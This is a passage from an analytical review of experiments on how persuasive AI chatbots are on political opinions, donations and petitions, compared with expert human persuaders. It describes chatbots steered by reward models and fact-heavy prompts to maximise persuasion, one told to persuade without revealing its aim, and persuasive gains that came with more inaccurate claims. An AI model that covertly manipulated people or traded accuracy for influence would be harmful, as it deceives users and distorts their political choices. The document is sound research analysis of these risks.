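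Hackenburg and colleagues reply that comparisons between methods should carry over better than the absolute size of the effects. They cite earlier research in which treatments' effects on paid online participants correlated strongly with their effects on nationally representative samples. This seems a reasonable defence, since the study's main purpose was to compare methods. It is weaker if a method works better on the kind of person who joins the study than on other people. For example, a prompt that fills the conversation with facts might do unusually well among people who have passed a writing test and are being paid for their attention.

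Adding participants also does not make up for having few models or prompts. Among the commercial models, which their developers had trained in different ways, the researchers estimated that a tenfold increase in computing for general training added 0.32 points to persuasion, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. They had measured each model's own effect fairly precisely. The interval was wide because they had only a handful of models, which differed in many ways besides size, so another 50,000 participants would hardly have narrowed it.

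The link between facts and persuasion is also hard to estimate precisely. Across prompts, the correlation between the average number of factual claims and the persuasive effect was 0.77, with an uncertainty interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The interval is wide because the estimate, although based on tens of thousands of conversations, compares only eight prompts, repeated in four sets of conversations.

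A larger British sample also can't show what happens in other countries. The university experiments were less precise, but they covered three countries and real elections, so they provide better evidence that chatbots can persuade people in different political settings. However, participants in those experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out in its summary of the research. Adding more participants who knew this would not show how people react when they don't know.

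## What makes a chatbot politically persuasive

The chatbots in the 2025 experiments were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. Telling them to do so increased their effect more than giving them personal information about the participant did. The table shows the average gain, in points, that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for each change across their three experiments.

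| Change | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a short written message, GPT-4o | 2.94 | 1.45 to 4.43 |
| Conversation instead of a short written message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 2.55 to 4.65 |
| Ten times as much computing in general training, all models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Reward model picks the replies, open models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
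| Reward model picks the replies, commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Training on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |

These gains cannot simply be added together, because they come from tests on different models and two changes may work in the same way, for example by making the chatbot offer more facts.

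### Conversation compared with a written message

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. The message moved them by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. The researchers report that conversations with the same models moved people 41% and 52% further, respectively. The 52% figure follows from their estimates, but the 41% figure looks slightly low, since GPT-4o's conversations moved people 2.94 points further than its message, which is 48% of 6.1.

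The experiment shows that a conversation persuades better than a short text, but not why. The reason may be that people in a conversation can raise objections and get answers, or that they spend about nine minutes on the subject, while most people can read 200 words in a minute or so. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that read an article for nine minutes.

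### Model size

Larger models are usually better at most tasks, so they might also be more persuasive. To test this fairly, the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same conversational training on 100,000 ordinary, non-persuasive conversations. They measured size by the amount of computation used in a model's general training.

Among these models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.83 points (interval 1.42 to 2.25). In the first experiment, the effect rose from 1.24 points for the smallest Qwen to 8.70 for the largest Llama, which was built with about 5,000 times as much computation. Each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points, so each further point requires far more computation than the last. If the trend for all models continued in a straight line, a hundredfold increase beyond the most advanced models of the time would add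 3.19 points, but that increase is well outside the range the researchers tested.

A commercial model's size was a poor guide to how persuasive it was. In the third experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 points, compared with 10.51 for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 for Grok-3, although the other two probably took five to twelve times as much computation to train. These ratios are rough because the companies do not publish how much computation they use. The study's tables contain two estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4o, one four times the other.

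### Post-training

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger difference than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, assuming the two versions were otherwise equivalent. This is plausible, but they could not see what OpenAI had changed.

If they are right, a company can make its chatbot considerably more persuasive in an ordinary update, perhaps without intending to. A test of one version is then weak evidence about the next. This also limits how well the 2025 figures apply to chatbots today, since the newest GPT-4o in the experiments dates from March 2025 and developers have released several generations of models since. The comparisons between methods may still hold better than the effect sizes, but only new experiments could confirm that.

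The reward model and supervised fine-tuning were meant specifically to increase persuasion. To build the reward model, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict from an unfinished conversation how persuaded the participant would be at the end. At every turn, the reward model scored the chatbot's 12 or 20 draft replies, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

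This worked well on open models. For a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the persuasive effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points, the 51% increase reported in the abstract. That made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 in the same experiment. The effect of the 405-billion-parameter Llama rose from 7.64 to 9.76.

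Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial chatbots. Their experiment supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the small Llama model wrote the replies but a specially trained GPT-4o chose between them. The system therefore still depended on a large commercial model, as well as on tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes in opinion, which few groups have. A small reward model and less data might achieve the same result, but the researchers did not test this.

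The reward model helped commercial chatbots much less, possibly because their draft replies were too similar. Choosing the best of 12 replies only helps if some are better than others. If the persuasiveness of the drafts follows a normal distribution and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 will on average be 1.63 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical draft, and the best of 20 will be 1.87 more persuasive. Going from 12 drafts to 20 therefore raises the gain by only about 15%, whereas doubling the standard deviation would double it. The researchers compared only drafts written under the same prompt, and they expect that a system that also chose between rhetorical strategies would do better.

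Supervised fine-tuning on 9,270 conversations in which participants' recorded opinions changed a lot had no reliable effect on persuasion. This is probably because recorded opinions can change for reasons other than how well the chatbot argued. The participant may have been easy to persuade, or may have moved the slider carelessly the first time. A chatbot trained to imitate these conversations therefore learns many habits that had nothing to do with the change.

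### Personalisation

Tailoring arguments to each person, known as microtargeting, made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive in the experiments, adding 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Many people worry that AI will persuade this way.

In the first experiment, the chatbot received only the participant's rating and explanation. The researchers then tried two more elaborate methods. In the second experiment, they trained models on conversations that came with details such as age, education, ideology and party. In the second and third experiments, they let the reward model use the same details when it chose replies. No method added as much as a full point in any experiment.

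This is good evidence that a short personal profile adds little. It is weaker evidence about tailoring in general, because a chatbot without a profile can still adapt to what someone tells it. If Anna writes that she takes a local bus to work, any of the chatbots can use that in its next reply, so the comparison measures only the benefit of knowing something about her in advance. A company with years of someone's messages would also know much more than these chatbots did.

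### Rhetorical strategies

The prompts made a larger difference. The next table compares each one with the basic prompt, which told the chatbot only to be as persuasive as it could. The last column shows the average number of checkable claims the chatbots made per conversation in the third experiment.

| Prompt | What the chatbot should do | Gain over basic prompt (95% interval) | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
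| Information | Give many high-quality facts and much evidence | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Use any of the other strategies, or none | 1.37 (0.92 to 1.81) | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | 1.26 (0.81 to 1.71) | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 0.04 (−0.41 to 0.49) | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | – | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and tell stories | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.43) | 6.9 |
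| Moral reframing | Connect the policy to the person's moral values | −0.78 (−1.23 to −0.33) | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views first, then argue | −1.53 (−1.96 to −1.10) | 2.4 |

Political scientists have long disagreed about how readily facts change people's political views. According to theories of motivated reasoning, people resist facts that threaten their political identity, so a campaigner should appeal to their values and loyalties instead. Other researchers have found that new information usually moves people towards the position it supports, whatever they believed before, and the chatbot experiments favour this second view.

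Stories and careful listening may still work well for human campaigners. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may see an AI as less empathic, which would weaken these strategies. A chatbot also has no personal experiences to share. Deep canvassing was further limited because conversations averaged only seven turns, so a chatbot that spent the first few asking questions had little time left to argue.

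### Does the number of facts explain persuasion?

The researchers' main explanation for their results is information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point gain in persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The reward model's results fit this pattern. It added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, where it worked well, but only 0.32 to the commercial models in the third experiment, where it had little effect.

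To see how far this explanation goes, the researchers first used a random forest, a method that combines many simple decision rules, to predict the number of claims from the experimental conditions alone: the experiment, model, post-training, prompt and personalisation. They then tested how well this predicted number accounted for people's final opinions.

They compared the result with two other equations. The baseline equation used only people's initial opinions and which experiment they were in. The upper-bound equation also included the best prediction of opinion change that a random forest could make from the conditions. The share that information density explains is roughly

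(fit with predicted claims − baseline fit) / (upper-bound fit − baseline fit)

where "fit" is R², the share of variation in people's final opinions for which an equation accounts. The answer was 44% across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models. These are shares of the differences between conditions. They do not mean that facts explain 44% of why one person changed their mind and another did not.

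Predicting the number of claims from the randomly assigned conditions removes an important source of error. A curious participant might ask more questions, get more facts in reply and also be more open to persuasion. Comparing conversations with many and few claims would then make facts look more persuasive than they are. The prediction avoids this because it depends only on those conditions, not on what each participant did.

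But they randomised the prompts and models, not the number of claims. The analysis shows that claims cause persuasion only if the prompts and models have no other effect on persuasion that rises and falls with the number of claims. This is hard to believe, because a prompt that asks for evidence probably also makes replies longer, more confident and more relevant to the policy. If people were responding to length alone, the number of claims would still predict persuasion very well. A direct test would randomly vary the number of claims while keeping length and tone the same. The same group later tested the effects of writing speed and length in the 2026 contest with expert humans.

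Some of the results fit the explanation poorly. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was 0.91 points less persuasive. The persuasive gain per added claim also varied. On the larger set of issues in the first experiment, the information prompt added 6.4 claims and 2.65 points compared with the basic prompt, or about 0.41 points per claim. In the third experiment, it added 17.5 claims but only 2.81 points, or 0.16 per claim. Either additional facts become less persuasive as their number grows, or something other than their number also affects persuasion.

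The four models in the third experiment show the same problem. In each cell of this table, the first number is for the information prompt and the second is for all other prompts combined.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Share of claims rated accurate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 / 2.9 | 84% / 90% | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 / 9.4 | 62% / 78% | 15.4 / 11.8 |
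| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 / 8.3 | 72% / 82% | 15.5 / 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 / 13.0 | 45% / 73% | 11.8 / 9.0 |

Every model made more claims and was more persuasive when given the information prompt. But the number of claims alone can't explain the differences between models, because Grok-3 made the most claims and was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o.

The Canadian experiment by Lin and colleagues gives some further support, since a chatbot told to avoid facts became much less persuasive. That instruction must also have changed other things about the conversation, so the experiment has the same weakness as the information prompt. The evidence makes it likely that facts, or at least claims that look like facts, are an important cause of persuasion. The 44% figure is less secure, because it probably includes the effects of other qualities that come with such claims.

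### Persuasion and accuracy

The fact-checking model gave the chatbots' claims an average score of 77 out of 100 and rated 81% of them as accurate. However, several of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Although the information prompt asked for high-quality facts, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate with it, compared with 78% with other prompts. The model also made about three times as many claims, so a typical participant would have read about 17 accurate claims instead of seven, and about ten inaccurate ones instead of two. The newer GPT-4o was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one, and the reward model reduced the accuracy of open models by 2.2 points.

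Greater persuasiveness did not always come with lower accuracy. Among the open models with identical conversational training, larger models were more persuasive and more accurate, and accuracy rose 5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computation. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same. It therefore seems possible to make a persuasive chatbot more accurate, although the methods that increased persuasion most in these experiments reduced accuracy.

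Accuracy figures from different experiments are hard to compare. Although the second and third experiments used the same set of issues, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 80% in the second and 89% in the third, and GPT-4.5 scored 70% and 81%. Comparisons within one experiment are safer. In the second experiment, the much older GPT-3.5 scored 83%, 13 points higher than GPT-4.5.

A chatbot's false claims may be a by-product of trying to say a great deal, or they may persuade people more than true ones, since a chatbot can invent exactly the statistic it needs. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the by-product explanation. When they told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it was 0.73 points less persuasive than the same model under the ordinary information prompt, with an interval from −1.74 to 0.28, so any benefit from the instruction must have been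 very small.

This was a weak test of whether lies persuade, because the model hardly followed the instruction to make things up. Its share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points. The result shows only that the instruction didn't make this model more persuasive. A chatbot that invented most of its evidence might have been more or less persuasive.

The researchers also compared conditions statistically, counting all claims and inaccurate claims separately. In the third experiment, each accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion. Each inaccurate claim was associated with 0.30 points less than an accurate one (interval 0.08 to 0.51 less), and so with almost no added persuasion. The disadvantage was larger in the first conversations of the first experiment, but those included small models that made many mistakes and probably argued badly in other ways. The other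 two sets of conversations gave no clear answer. Inaccurate claims did not have a significant advantage in any set.

The AI Security Institute suggests that a chatbot that has to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material. This would explain why accuracy fell with the information prompt, but not why the newer GPT-4o was less accurate than the older version even when it made fewer claims. The newer version made 9.4 claims per conversation with ordinary prompts, and 78% were accurate. The older version made 10.9 with the information prompt, and 84% were accurate. Something in the newer version's training probably also lowered its accuracy.

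Costello and colleagues (2026) tested the role of accuracy more directly, in experiments where a chatbot promoted conspiracy theories. Requiring the chatbot to be accurate made it much less able to promote them. This is compatible with the finding that falsehoods added little in the political experiments. A chatbot can argue for or against building high-speed rail without inventing anything, because there are true and relevant arguments on both sides, but it has far fewer true facts to use when promoting a false conspiracy theory. An accuracy rule may therefore protect well against chatbots that spread falsehoods but do little to stop one-sided persuasion about policies.

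### The most persuasive combination

A political campaign would not choose its model and prompt at random, so the average effect in the experiments understates what it could achieve. To estimate the effect of the best combination, Hackenburg and colleagues used another random forest to predict how persuasive each combination of conditions would be. They selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how much those participants' opinions had changed. Each prediction came from a version of the random forest trained without that conversation, so a participant's unusually large change of opinion could not cause their own conversation to be selected.

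The average effect in the 500 conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 points across all conditions. Chance could move this estimate by about 1.4 points in either direction if scores varied as much as in the rest of the study. Among people who initially disagreed with the policy, the effect was 26.5 points in the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues and 26.1 in the accepted manuscript, compared with 15.2 across all conditions. These people had more room to move towards the chatbot's position than people who already agreed with it.

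In these conversations, the chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims, and the fact-checking model rated 30% of them inaccurate. The estimate describes the best combinations the researchers tried, so other models or methods could exceed it.

Getting close to this maximum took little technical effort. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 reached 15.5 points, averaged over conversations with and without the reward model. The reward model added only 1.3 points to GPT-4.5's average effect. Anyone with access to this commercial chatbot and a suitable prompt could therefore have achieved most of the effect without any special training of the model. A campaign would find it harder to get people to talk with the chatbot for nine minutes.

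### What remained after a month

A month later, the researchers again asked participants from the first experiment for their opinions on the same policies. They compared people who had talked with GPT-4o to the control group, using only those who answered both times.

| What participants did | Effect immediately | Effect after a month (95% interval) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation, on one of ten issues | 8.80 | 3.17 (2.14 to 4.19) | 36% |
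| Second conversation, on the larger set of issues | 8.99 | 3.75 (2.88 to 4.62) | 42% |
| Read a 200-word message | 6.05 | 3.00 (1.51 to 4.50) | 50% |

A single conversation with the chatbot had some lasting influence, since a difference of three or four points remained a month later. This is also evidence that people were not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, because that motive should have weakened by then.

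But the conversation's advantage over a written message shrank from about 3 points immediately afterwards to almost nothing a month later. The intervals are wide, so conversation may still have had a modest advantage that the follow-up could not detect. Still, for a campaign that cares about opinions on a distant election day, these results give little reason to prefer a nine-minute conversation to a short text that is much easier to deliver.

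The follow-up covered only the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If the largest effects faded at the same rate, a shift of 15.9 points would shrink to about 6 after a month. The effects of conversations with many more facts might last longer because the facts give people more reasons to hold their new opinion, or fade faster because people forget most of the details.

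## Chatbots against expert human persuaders

An effect of nine or ten points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments between 16 October 2025 and 13 May 2026. The 6,923 persuadees had 18,978 conversations, each with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as an active control, a neutral chatbot. The team first published the results in June as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. The revised preprint, from November, limits the claim in its title to text-based dialogue, changes some figures and adds a follow-up.

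Earlier research had mostly found AI and humans about equally persuasive. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an experiment with 4,955 people, GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as those of human experts, and more so on some issues. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 did about as well as humans in live debates. It did better only when it knew personal details such as its opponent's age and politics, in which case it was more persuasive about 64% of the time. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 2025 review that pooled seven studies and found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average, with large differences between models.

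### The human persuaders and their incentives

The researchers recruited four groups of people to compete with AI.

- The random laypeople were 132 Prolific workers, chosen to represent the UK population. They earned £12 an hour, and the best tenth received an extra £10.
- The selected laypeople were 87 of the best performers in a four-round tournament, which lasted three weeks and included 9,475 conversations. They earned £24 an hour.
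- The elite debaters were 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They included four world champions and 11 continental champions, and had competed for almost nine years on average. They earned £30 an hour, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research.
- The professional canvassers were 19 people from a British fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance.

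The top four persuaders in each group except the random laypeople won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI, so someone who moved opinions two-thirds as far as AI did would earn £10. Debaters earned an average of £159 from these bonuses in the first experiment.

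The debaters also voted on which policies they expected to argue for most persuasively, and all the groups then used the same ten. These included keeping the monarchy, banning social media for under-16s and raising the state pension age. The AI persuaders had an advantage too, because they were prompted to give many facts, the approach that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

| Human group | Human effect against control | AI's lead over the group (95% interval) |
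|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI's effect was about 12.9 points, roughly 50% larger than the elite debaters'. The selected laypeople did better than the random ones, but they had also practised in the tournament and had more money at stake, so talent alone doesn't explain the difference. Despite their experience, the canvassers did no better than the selected laypeople. Canvassing is mostly spoken, and its skills may not carry over well to typing.

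Some people could have been as persuasive as AI even if the average person was not. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in those experiments. The method pulls extreme estimates towards the group average, because a persuader with only about twenty conversations can do well by luck. Without this correction, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's at the 5% level. If every human had been exactly as persuasive as AI, chance would have produced about 16 such results.

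The elite debaters hardly differed in persuasiveness. The statistical model estimated the variation in their true persuasiveness at zero, presumably because any differences were too small to detect with so few conversations each. This makes it unlikely that the researchers missed an exceptional debater in the sample, though such people may exist outside it.

AI was also more persuasive on each of the ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who began with little support for the policy (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial support) than among those who already favoured it (3.7 points at the 75th), who had less room to increase their support. The lead was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

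### Coaching the debaters

Chess and Go players have learned from programs that beat them, and debaters might do the same. Forty-three of the debaters returned for the second experiment. They spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them chat with the AI, read its prompt and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee. They could also stop at any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written in their place.

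With coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may not have made them more persuasive. AI still led by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7).

This is not comparable with the 4.6-point lead in the table, which pools AI's results across experiments. When the researchers estimated AI's effect separately for each experiment, its lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. The debaters' improvement accounts for only part of that reduction.

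Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training humans does not appear to close the gap, but their experiment shows only that a short course does not close it. Eight hours is very little training for people who have spent years learning a different style of argument. The debaters' extra claims also show a practical limit. A 54% increase took them from about three claims per conversation to between four and five, while the AI made about 37.

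### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to respond. AI averaged 294 words and responded in under a second. Over a typical conversation of seven turns, the person being persuaded would receive about 2,000 words from AI and fewer than 400 from a debater.

To test whether this difference explained AI's lead, the researchers added a version of the AI that had to write about 51 words per message and wait about 92 seconds before replying. The delay was easy to impose, but the models were bad at keeping to a word count, and some consistently wrote too much or too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

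new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 61 halfway through, the new target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words. If the model averages 41 words for the rest of the experiment, its overall average will be 51.

The slower, briefer AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary AI (2.8 to 5.5).

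This is good evidence that AI's lead over the best humans came from how much it could write in the time available. Without that advantage, the AI still had an effect of nearly ten points, which matched that of champion debaters who had prepared for weeks and was about twice that of random laypeople in the first experiment. Limiting the length and speed of a chatbot's messages would therefore make it less persuasive, but it would still be a strong persuader.

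The experiment changed message length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more. Long waits might have bored people, and short messages may also have left less room for argument. Persuadees' ratings favour the explanation based on message length, because their scores for the AI's arguments and for how much they had learned both fell by about 11.8 points, while their enjoyment fell by 6.4.

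### Facts or sheer volume

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI's speed advantage over people is mainly in delivering facts. The limits reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. In the first two experiments, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across the human groups and versions of the AI. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasive effect between AI and humans.

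As in 2025, the researchers did not vary the number of facts separately from length, so length could explain the same pattern. The number of facts also doesn't easily explain the tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters. The slowed AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the debaters, who wrote slightly longer messages. When the limits cut the AI from 37 claims to 12, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. If the same relationship held between the AI and the debaters, the slowed AI should have beaten them by about 3.6 points, well outside the interval around the actual result. The debaters seem to have persuaded more with each claim, perhaps because they chose their facts better or explained them more fully. The evidence therefore better supports the volume of text than the number of facts as the source of AI's lead.

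### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation that lasted a median of ten minutes, persuadees could give any part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. It was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve in practice.

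According to the revised preprint, AI raised giving by 21.3 points compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. One point is one penny, so people gave about 15p more on average after talking with AI than with a canvasser. In the June version, the effect was smaller for AI, at 17.2 points (11.3 to 23.1), and almost the same for the canvassers, at 6.4 (0.0 to 12.8).

The June version described AI as nearly three times as effective, and the new figures make the ratio a little over three. This ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect in the June version could have been anywhere from close to zero to nearly 13 points. AI would have been many times as effective if the canvassers' effect was near zero, but the ratio would have been much smaller if it was near 13 points. The difference in pence is more reliable.

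In the June analysis, the share of people who donated anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI than with canvassers, and donors gave 12.9p more on average.

The researchers also asked persuadees about seven ways their partner might have encouraged them to give, such as stirring their emotions or helping them plan a donation. AI scored higher on all seven, although its instructions covered only one. The AI may have used a wide range of techniques, but people who enjoyed the conversation or had just given money may also have rated everything about their partner more generously. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about why AI raised more.

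Giving away part of a small bonus is easier than giving one's own money. The firm's earlier donors had given an average of about £36 each, and the canvassers' skills may matter more when a donation is large enough to make people hesitate. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their test was low-stakes and that results might differ for large or regular donations. Still, the experiment measured money that people actually gave up, which an opinion scale cannot do.

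### What remained after five to ten months

In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and no difference in donations remained.

This does not show that human persuasion fades faster. If the debaters' 8.3-point effect had shrunk in the same proportion as AI's, about 1.2 points would have remained, and AI's lead would have been only 0.7 points. If scores varied as much as in the 2025 experiments, detecting that lead would take around 8,000 people per group. The debaters had only 1,030 conversations in the first experiment.

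The result also suggests that persuasion fades quickly at first and more slowly later. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month in the 2025 British study, and co-author David Rand gave a figure of one-third for the United States. If AI's effect kept falling to 40% of its size each month, about 1% would remain after five months, or 0.1 of the original 12.9 points. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

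Unlike the four experiments, the follow-up was not preregistered, so nobody can check that the researchers chose their analysis before seeing the data. This matters most for an effect as small as 1.9 points. People who answer a survey many months later may also differ from those who do not.

How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's purpose. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor's enthusiasm later disappears. A campaign that wants to change votes would have to talk to people shortly before the election or return to them repeatedly.

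### Whether the contest was fair to the humans

All the conversations were in writing, which suits a language model better than someone who talks to people for a living. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might be more persuasive in speech or face to face, where rapport could matter more. But they cite earlier experiments that found only a small benefit from video over text in political messages, and no increase in persuasion from careful, non-judgmental listening in video conversations. This evidence is indirect, because none of it compares a person with an AI in speech.

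Persuaders and persuadees were also strangers, and persuadees did not know whether their partner was human. The debaters therefore had no relationship to draw on, as a sister or colleague would. The revised preprint cites research on campaign texting, political argument on social media and WhatsApp groups, all settings where people already try to persuade each other in writing. The comparison is most relevant to those settings and much less relevant to persuasion within families or at work.

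Human persuaders had time to prepare but could not paste in prepared text. Without that rule, a debater with a file of polished paragraphs could have sent 300 words as quickly as the AI did. The rule also kept persuaders from copying a chatbot's answers, which would have pitted AI against AI. But human campaigners often work from scripts and templates, and the amount of text seems to explain most of AI's lead, so a fair test of well-prepared humans would let them paste paragraphs they had written themselves.

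Another objection concerns the audience. The people being persuaded earned about £12 an hour and stayed for a median of 14 minutes. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, and he suspects that willing participants hold their views less firmly. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that such long conversations would be difficult to reproduce outside paid surveys, and that a message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness.

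AI and the human persuaders both had an attentive audience, so that alone cannot explain AI's lead, but it probably helped AI more. People who are being paid will read a 294-word reply, but people who get it as an unexpected text message may delete it. If people read only the first 50 words, the conversation becomes more like the one in which AI and the coached debaters tied. AI's lead over experts could therefore shrink considerably outside surveys, even if both still persuaded some people.

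It is also debatable whether writing quickly is a persuasive skill at all. *Artificial Influence* (2023), by Burtell and Woodside, predicted that AI might out-persuade people partly because it never tires, costs less and can produce many possible replies. On this view, speed is a main reason AI is persuasive, and an experiment that removes it tests a product nobody would use. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise treat the speed difference as a structural feature of conversations between people and AI. Keeping that difference is right for estimating what a campaign could do with a chatbot, but it doesn't show that AI has better arguments than champion debaters, because AI did no better than they did at equal speed and length.

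The experiments on opinions used six models: ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Developers have since released newer models, and the results do not show how far those would outperform expert human persuaders. Newer models are unlikely to gain much by writing even more, because 2,000 words already take more than eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. They would have to persuade mainly by making better use of the same amount of text.

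## From survey answers to actions and elections

A higher rating on a 0-to-100 scale helps a campaign only if it leads to votes, signatures or money. In the contest with canvassers, a chatbot got people to give away part of a £1 bonus. The 2026 political-action study covered more kinds of action and compared the methods that change opinions with those that get people to act.

### Signing petitions and giving money

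For the political-action study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with UK adults recruited through Prolific. The first, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants, and the second, in March 2026, had 9,950. About 3,200 people took part in both. A computer assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, such as the Woodland Trust's petition to protect trees or the Electoral Reform Society's petition to make seats in Parliament match how people vote.

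About four-fifths of the participants then talked with a chatbot instructed to get them to sign the petition without revealing this aim. The rest chatted about a neutral subject such as recycling. Conversations averaged 4.9 turns and seven minutes, and afterwards everyone could sign.

| Action | Experiment | Effect of the persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 2025 | +12.8 percentage points |
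| Signing the petition | 2026 | +19.7 percentage points |
| Donating from a bonus of £0.50 to £4 | 2025 | +4.9% of the bonus, about 8p |
| Leaving money raised in the study with the petition's organisation, not another charity | 2025 | +11.3 percentage points |
| Clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise 3p per click | 2025 | +2.3 clicks |
| Directing 25p to the petition's organisation | 2026 | +6.1 percentage points |

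The petition effects are in percentage points, so an effect of 19.7 means that about 20 more people in every 100 signed. The clicking result is the least robust, because it loses statistical significance when the petition on child poverty is excluded.

The researchers also reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petitions. The effects in their own study were as large as those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and often larger. But signing was easy because the form was short and appeared straight after the conversation. A campaign whose supporters have to find the petition themselves would probably get fewer signatures from the same conversation.

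### Why a method can change opinions without producing more action

The 2025 experiment had 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Their effects on support for the petition were almost uncorrelated with their effects on signing it, with a correlation of 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the 2026 experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

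Because these correlations compare methods, not people, someone who comes to support a petition could still be more likely to sign it. The correlations suggest that the chatbot that wins the most support will not necessarily collect the most signatures, but even this is uncertain because they are based on so few points. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong link is possible.

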